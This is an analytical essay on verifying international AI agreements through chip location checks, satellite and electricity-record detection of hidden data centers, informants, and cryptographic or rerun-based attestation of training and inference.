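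The Act allows weak forms of tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company statements, and timed signals. A company's statement would be of little use against a buyer that lies.

Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software, but it has not said when the requirement will start. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted across all manufacturers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the software's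 attestation feature works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The same article cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

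Critics also doubted that manufacturers could comply within 180 days of the Act's passage, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. Supporters reply that the chips don't need a new design. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, points to Nvidia documents showing that its processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months. Developers have shown a basic version working on H100s. IAPS estimated that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak, since Nvidia is about to require a form of it from some customers.

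Other objections concern security and trust. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that any tracking system would give attackers a new target. Industry critics add that foreign customers may avoid chips that report their location, which could benefit Huawei. Supporters answer that owners would not have to connect every chip to a network, because the Act also allows inspections. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind American ones in quality and quantity, which limits how many customers would switch.

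Customers worry most about a kill switch, a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" such features. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A manufacturer could still choose to add either.

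Chinese authorities have publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the proposed law. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. A timing check needs neither, and it doesn't reveal the data a chip is processing. But a state that accepts location checks on its chips might reasonably worry that remote control will follow. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could disable a chip whose location they can't verify, and the *5G CATS* system would suspend a chip that misses a check until it passes the next one.

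### Why a rival state is harder to track than a smuggler

An export control official wants to know whether a chip has entered China, and locating it to within 20 miles is often enough. Verifying an agreement with China is harder, because the verifier needs to know whether a chip already in China is inside the declared data center. A rival could keep chips in an undeclared building 10 miles from the declared one, and they would pass a check accurate only to 20 miles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. The verifier would then need trusted equipment at or near each declared site, in a country whose government might want to interfere with it.

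Chips sold before the rules took effect are another gap. A software update could add location checks to some of them, but a rival would not install it on chips it meant to hide. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies older chips by a physical fingerprint instead of a built-in key, but this also requires the operator's cooperation. The old chips will not wear out soon either. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, less than 5 percent of them would fail in a decade, although the rate may rise as chips age. Verifiers would have to find unregistered chips by other means, such as satellite searches for undeclared data centers.

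The American tracking rules do not cover Chinese-made chips. China is trying to rely less on foreign suppliers, and Transformer reported in 2025 that the country was seeking to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines, but Chinese manufacturers can use its older deep-ultraviolet machines instead. The MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defense package, would ban exports of the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines to China.

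A remote check on a Chinese chip would also require the leader to trust the chip's manufacturer, which might, for example, keep copies of the secret keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks built into chips, and warns that the parties might have to replace insecure chips. China would have the same doubts about chips from Nvidia. For chips that a rival makes itself, a register is more promising than a remote check, because inspectors can count the chips at the factory without relying on their keys. But the rival would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive plants.

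Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show who was using the chips or what for. Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American cloud company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026, the US government tried to address part of this problem by prohibiting China from renting large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Such audits could reveal that a rival had rented enough chips abroad for a prohibited training run, but the verifier would still need evidence of what those chips had computed.

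## Finding undeclared data centers

Verifiers may still be able to detect chips that are missing from the register and don't respond to remote checks, because a building full of running chips uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. They can look for such buildings in satellite and aerial images and electricity records, and seek out people who know where one is.

Public researchers have become good at examining a building that someone already suspects, but they have published much less about searching a whole country for an unreported site. Searching matters more when a rival is cheating.

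### What is visible from outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with more chips needs more cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for surveying AI data centers notes that modern ones produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, on the roof or around the building. In images, this equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Analysts also look for backup generators, usually diesel units in a row beside the building, and for a substation, where the site connects to the grid. Together, these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

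An analyst can identify these features in a satellite image whose pixels each cover 50 centimeters of ground, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Commercial suppliers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $140 million. A government could afford that, but picking out the right building is harder than buying the images.

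Construction is easier to notice than operation. A large site takes months or years to build, and even free satellite images with 10-meter pixels show land being cleared and buildings going up. FAS followed a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose owner, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders a way to check its statement.

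Satellite images reveal less once a site is finished. FAS concludes that they are better for tracking construction than for identifying data centers from scratch. But old images are easy to obtain, so a verifier who suspects a finished building can look back at its construction.

Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run constantly. They think verifiers could have ordinary and infrared satellite surveillance ready within a year, but doubt that either could distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

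Aircraft provide much finer detail than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. According to FAS, a chartered plane photographed xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2025. The company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Overhead images thus revealed a violation and later confirmed that it had ended. The United States allowed the flight, but a rival state can close its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Satellites need no permission, and arms control treaties have long protected them.

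### Measuring a known site

To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures features such as their fans and floor area. From the specifications of hundreds of products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The calculation is then:

power for computing equipment = (heat removed per unit × number of units) ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment, gives the number of chips.

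At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the cooling-water flow listed in a permit document works out to about 212 megawatts.

The method is usually less exact than this. Where another estimate was available for comparison, Epoch AI's was between 77 and 118 percent of it. That range may understate the error, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same reference figures. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

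Permits and companies' published figures fill some of the gaps. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permit documents often give the number and capacity of the generators. A state hiding a data center would not provide any of this information, so verifiers would lack some of the evidence that makes Epoch AI's estimates reliable.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) surveyed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites and 44 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true share is between 30 and 79 percent.

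This is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, social media or someone else's database, and then studies it in images. In one case, analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts do sometimes find a site by chance, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but these companies were not trying to hide their sites.

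The remaining 54 percent of capacity is not necessarily hidden, because most of the sites in the survey are in the United States and it generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may have missed many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold significant computing capacity.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of a large data center in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, Cottier and Bye examined a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus is one of the largest data centers in China by AI computing capacity, but they estimated that it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

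Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists what analysts saw at each stage. Land clearing began in October 2023. In June 2025 they judged that the first building was running, partly from colored streaks over its cooling fans. (Moving blades can leave these streaks because a satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments.) In March 2026 there was water vapor above that building's cooling towers, but not above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to about 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The north zone of the campus lacked the cooling equipment that AI chips would need.

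The analysts did this without Huawei's permission, using images and public documents. But Horinger was never a secret. Construction began after an official ceremony, and a local government announcement helped the analysts estimate when a fourth building would open. The study is good evidence that verifiers could monitor a known site in a rival's territory, but the analysts did not test whether verifiers could find a site that the rival had kept secret.

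The images show more about a site's power than about its chips. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses two models of Huawei's Ascend chips, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A typical mix of Nvidia chips provides about 945. If the site used that mix with the same 170 megawatts, it would hold about 160,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate.

Less efficient chips make a site easier to find because they need more power and cooling for the same computing capacity. At Horinger's ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, twice the usual rule of thumb. As chips become more efficient, sites become harder to find, because a building with the same power and cooling can hold more computing capacity.

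### How small a site satellites can find

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. Its results are the best public evidence on how small a data center can be and still be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

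Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could recognise half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so recognition might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the program recognised, or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data center. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, searching a country with five million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms to investigate.

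Cooling is also a physical reason to expect detection to fail somewhere near this size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which its owner would normally remove with large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. These are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

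A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, the chips and their cooling fit in a 12-meter container, and the outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning. Aerial photographs can settle some doubtful cases at the middle size, but they also show only the outside of the building.

This argument seems stronger than Clymer's test, because it doesn't depend on one program or a handful of images. But it relies mostly on American buildings and standard equipment, so verifiers would need to know what is normal in the country they are searching.

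### Electricity records

A data center uses almost as much electricity at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady load of 10 megawatts is large enough for the utility supplying it to notice. If verifiers could see the utility's records, they could list every customer with this pattern and compare the list with the declared sites.

The list would include many customers who have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging about 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock. The list would also include ordinary data centers. Researchers estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 megawatts, but thought this was probably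 too low.

Smaller sites are harder to pick out. A 1-megawatt load could belong to a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with overhead images. Verifiers could quickly dismiss a 10-megawatt customer that is plainly a paper mill, but would want to look more closely at one that appears to be an empty warehouse. A cryptocurrency mine is probably the hardest to rule out from above, since it is also a building full of processors that need cooling. Because the images and records are independent, a site that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other.

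The main difficulty is getting access to utility records. A government that wants to know whether its own companies are hiding data centers can require utilities to hand them over. But when the government itself is suspected of cheating, it controls both the records and the site. Foreign verifiers would need its cooperation to see the records, and some way of knowing that they were complete. Koopmanschap and Barten also think the owner of a data center of any size could defeat this kind of monitoring fairly easily.

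### Detection limits when the owner is hiding the site

The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, under the same assumption about chip speed as before.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If the owner is not hiding it | If the owner is hiding it | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
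|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but verifiers cannot rule it out | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable | Verifiers cannot rule it out | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much harder to detect | Images and electricity records fail | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinguishing signs outside | Images and electricity records fail | 8 years |

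A data center can be about ten times as large and still escape detection if its owner conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images, aerial images and electricity records would each be only partly effective at finding a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and would fail to find one of 10,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that these figures have little support. The 10,000 limit for sites in the open rests on one public analysis, Clymer's. It shows that detection is possible at that size, but smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have secret capabilities. The figures for hidden sites are even less certain, because Koopmanschap and Barten did not study concealment in depth. They note that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, so no hidden cluster can be larger than that. This limit is very loose, since a million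 chips in one place would make one of the largest data centers in the world.

As with inspections, whether these detection limits are good enough depends on the training compute the rule allows. A ban on training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP would give verifiers years to find a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. Under the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in a month, and satellites would probably miss it even if its owner didn't try to hide it.

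A search that finds nothing is still evidence that there is no hidden site, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose the leader is 60 percent confident that the rival has no hidden site. If a search that would find such a site nine times in ten finds nothing, the leader's confidence should rise to 94 percent. If the search would find one only one time in five, confidence should rise to just 65 percent. Three independent searches with that one-in-five chance would together raise it to about 75 percent. These detection rates are invented. The real rates depend largely on what intelligence agencies can do, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

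### People who know about a site

Hundreds of people may know what is inside a building that looks ordinary from above. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 10-megawatt site costs about $380 million, and it needs people to build it, supply it, run it and train models in it. Any of them could tell verifiers where to look. Epoch AI used news about Madison County in a similar way, to decide which images to search.

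Scher lists eight measures for uncovering or preventing secret AI projects, roughly in order of priority, and puts whistleblowers first. He wants protected channels for reporting and strong incentives to use them. He would model the incentives on a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the SEC collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

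The SEC funds its rewards from penalties that offenders pay. This suits companies better than states, because a state that breaks an agreement may never pay a penalty, so the other parties would need to fund the rewards themselves. Asylum may matter more than money to someone whose government would treat the disclosure as treason, especially if it covers relatives who would otherwise stay behind. Smaller sites also have fewer potential informants, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect verifiers to get less information as the number of staff falls.

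Interviews let verifiers approach people who would not come forward on their own. Scher proposes asking researchers with the relevant skills, and officials likely to know about a secret project, whether anyone has done prohibited work since the agreement began. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. To protect researchers from mistreatment, Scher suggests that their own country might oversee the interviews. But if that country were running the secret project, its officials' presence would give them a strong reason to say nothing.

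Better lie detection would make interviews more informative. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a useful reason to investigate further, which seems right as long as nobody treats it as proof.

Intelligence agencies can also watch likely participants without their knowledge. Scher mentions intercepting communications, recruiting human sources, and searching financial information for signs that someone is renting AI chips or hiring researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centers contain many specialised components besides chips, and that their suppliers' public statements and confidential records could help expose a hidden site. Monitoring network traffic is less promising because, according to Koopmanschap and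 Barten, the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the site, so outside connections would give at best a weak signal.

Agencies have used similar methods to look for secret weapons programs, but Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find, since they leave little physical trace apart from their chips and data centers. Some violators might reveal themselves, for example by publishing their results because they oppose the ban on principle, but a disciplined state project would not.

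None of these sources is conclusive alone. An informant may be mistaken or may have invented the story for the reward, and a purchase may have an innocent explanation. Verifiers would need to check the report against images of the site and then, if it still looked suspicious, go inside. Scher suggests international search warrants for this, possibly approved by a judge the host country has accepted in advance.

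### Estimates of how much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing capacity a state could hide if verifiers used all these methods well. The estimate supports the group's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The group recommends the scenario but does not expect events to follow it.

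Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. For the other 1.5 percent, the scenario assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden all of these chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

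Even if verifiers located 98.5 percent of the chips, a far larger share than public researchers have found, the rest could still be enough for a prohibited run. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million chips, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. If each performed like an H100, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in a little over three months. To rule out a hidden stock of even 10,000 chips, verifiers would have to locate more than 99.95 percent of the total.

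The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will stay hidden. It calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, detection has to keep secret projects small enough that none gains that advantage before the agreement achieves its purpose.

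This standard is easier to meet than finding every site, but it depends on a forecast of AI progress as well as a count of chips. If a secret project found or stole much better training methods, the decade could shrink without any additional chips. The standard also offers little reassurance to a leader that considers the next generation of models dangerous in itself, because 300,000 hidden chips could train such a model long before they gave a rival any decisive advantage.

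## Proving what a declared training run did

Once verifiers know where a rival's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a beneficial model and a harmful one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Verifiers therefore need evidence about the computation itself. That evidence is attestation, and it comes in three forms:

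- **A chip report** is a signed statement, produced by the chip, of which software it is running. The verifier has to trust the chip.
- **A training record** contains the data, code and intermediate versions of a model, so that others can repeat parts of the run. The verifier has to trust the computer that repeats them.
- **A cryptographic proof** shows mathematically that a particular computation produced a particular result. The verifier has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

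### Reports from the chip itself

Chip reports come from confidential computing, which cloud companies offer to customers who want to keep their data private even from the cloud company. The customer's program runs in a protected part of the chip, where the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter it. The customer can check this remotely:

1. When the chip loads a program, its hardware computes a hash of it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same one.
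2. As in a location check, the customer sends the chip a new random message to sign with its secret key. The chip signs the hash along with it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

Under an AI agreement, the verifier would take the customer's place, and the expected program might be one that logs every training run. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* lists this kind of attestation as already available on Nvidia's H100. Attestation takes much less computing power than rerunning computations or proving them mathematically.

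But the technology isn't designed to withstand an opponent who takes the chip apart. According to noze, the vendor does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A state that owns the chips has unlimited physical access to them, and Shavit writes that hardware security experts generally expect anyone with such access to be able to defeat a chip's reports and its restrictions on software. Researchers have already published attacks that broke some implementations of confidential computing.

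Shavit would therefore back up the reports by physically inspecting randomly chosen chips. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors could visit the data center, or the operator could remove the storage devices and send the servers to a neutral site.

Inspections would not help against a dishonest manufacturer, which is a problem for location checks too. Publishing the design of the component that holds the key would partly remedy this by letting both sides look for flaws. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use such a design, called Caliptra. The verifier would still need to know that the chips in the data center match the published design.

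### Rerunning parts of a training run

A training record lets the verifier test the operator's account of a run by repeating some of the work. Shavit adapted the idea from proof of learning, a method that other researchers had developed to let people prove they had trained a model. His version works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved version is a checkpoint. The developer also keeps the code, the settings and the training data in the order the model received it.
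2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of all these files. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they commit the developer to them, because a file altered later would no longer match.
3. At random moments, built-in software on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it where the developer cannot change it.
4. Inspectors collect these hashes from a random sample of chips. For each one, the developer must produce a training record that accounts for the snapshot.
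5. The verifier picks random segments of the recorded run. Each segment starts at one checkpoint and ends at the next. A computer that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the second.
6. If the results match, the verifier uses the record to check whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshots connect the record to what the chips did. Without them, a developer could hand over an accurate record of some other run. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot captures only part of it, but even that part contains millions or billions of numbers. Two different training runs would almost never produce the same numbers.

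A verified record contains much more than the amount of compute. The verifier can check whether the data included code for attacking computer systems, measure how much of the training used a particular method, and test the finished model. This would let an agreement set rules that track the danger more closely than a compute threshold does.

The developer does not have to show the other side any of this material directly. Shavit would put the files on the trusted computer, disconnect it from all outside networks, and let only the results of the checks leave. But building such a computer may be difficult, because the United States and China would each have to believe that it repeats the work accurately and leaks nothing.

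### How many checks are enough

The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If 1 percent of the segments in a record are false, repeating 300 segments, each chosen independently at random, gives the verifier about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Chance that 300 checks find one |
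|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 26 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 3 percent |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 100,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3×10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about 21 hours at the speed assumed earlier. But if each checkpoint is a terabyte, the developer has to store 100,000 terabytes. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would cut the storage to a tenth, but the same 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of the run and take almost nine days.

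These figures assume that the verifier picks the segments at random after the developer has committed to the record, and that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false.

The verifier also has to decide how many chips to inspect for snapshots. Shavit calculates the number needed for a 90 percent chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end, if each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days. If the rival has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. They would need to examine only 60 a year to catch a run about thirteen times larger, because it would use many more of the rival's chips.

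Shavit estimates that an inspectorate would need about 230 people to watch for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed as inspectors in 2021. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is 30 million H100-equivalents, about twice what Epoch AI counted in early 2026. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspectorate would have to be about ten times as large.

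The calculation guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation. Inspectors also might not catch a run until 30 days after it ends, which would be too late to stop the developer from copying the model. Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips continuously, which requires more inspections.

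### Why honest reruns don't match exactly

Even when nobody cheats, running the same training steps twice can give slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small processors working at once, and the order of addition may depend on the chip and its software. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the small differences accumulate.

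The verifier therefore has to accept a near match. In the proof-of-learning method, the later checkpoint passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, and the bars stand for the distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights). The tolerance, ε, has to allow for ordinary rounding over the length of the segment.

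If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers will fail some checks. Even if a genuine segment failed only once in a thousand checks, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, which would be a serious matter between two suspicious governments. Loosening the tolerance too much lets false segments pass. If 1 percent of segments were false, a test that missed half of them would reduce the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks from 95 to 78 percent.

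Engineers can remove much of this variation by forcing the chips to do the operations in a fixed order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its work by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek also trains with such software. Repeating a run exactly still normally requires the same type of chip, so a verifier checking a run on Huawei chips would need Huawei chips that it trusted.

Another approach is to compare results in a way that ignores small differences. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a type of hash that stays similar when its input is similar, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one digit does. It applies this hash to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. This produces a compact fingerprint that a checker can use to detect whether a provider has changed the model it claims to run. *TopLoc*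 checks inference, where the weights stay fixed and errors do not build up as they do from one training step to the next.

### Records made to deceive

Deliberate falsification is a bigger problem than rounding. Researchers have produced false records that pass the original proof-of-learning checks. Those checks were designed to catch someone who falsely claims to have trained another person's model and never had the true record. A state hiding a prohibited run is better equipped. It has the true record, and Shavit assumes it might spend more computing power on falsifying that record than it spent on the run.

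Shavit proposes several defences against falsified training records. The developer would have to start every run from random weights generated in an agreed way, and commit to the data and settings before training begins. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an operator preparing a false record would not know all the tests it had to pass. None of these measures proves that falsification is impractical, and Shavit leaves finding a proof to future research.

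Committing to the data in advance is also difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and the data does not exist until it makes them. This problem was a minor exception in 2023, but reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training leading models.

### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The operator of an AI model first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. When the model answers a prompt, the operator computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, rerunning the model, or trusting the operator's chips.

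Until recently, these proofs took far too much computation to be useful for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. noze cites a 2025 preprint in which a system took 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a small model, Llama 3 8B. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

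On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators published FlashProve, a prototype that works on a much larger model. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). These proofs have uses ranging from consumer products to internal security, and Anthropic expects they could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

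*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. A single H100 with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens per second. This takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the tokens, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

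Checking a proof requires little equipment but takes some time. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor takes about 21 seconds to check it on a single thread. At that rate, one thread could check about 4,000 such proofs a day.

Proving a response takes 72 times as much computing as producing it, so an operator could not practically prove every response, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one response in 1,000 would add 7 to 9 percent to the operator's computing. If 3,000 of the responses were false, sampling at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. As with training records, the operator would have to commit to all its responses before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

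Mistakes in the software could still let a false proof through. The FlashProve team proved that their protocol is sound using Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast one for everyday use, and the two gave the same answer on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand.

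FlashProve would help with evaluation by letting a government that had tested a model check that later responses came from the same one. It does not cover training, so it does not show how anyone trained that model. Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs of large training runs in 2023 because they were too inefficient. Even if proving training added no more overhead than FlashProve adds to inference, fully proving a month-long run would take the same chips about six years.

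### Whether to allow training at all

Because inference is easier to check than training, some researchers want an agreement to allow only inference at first. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, set out in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), has a verification plan that starts with inference and adds verified training later. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes an inference-only agreement from one that permits training within set limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, with checks that developers respect them.

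The technical case for this order is strong. To check a response, a verifier needs a fixed model, a prompt and a little computation. Training is harder to check because the model changes at every step and pre-training can use trillions of tokens, while even a very long prompt contains about a million. The parties can also list the models they allow and treat anything else as a violation, so they don't have to agree on which training is dangerous.

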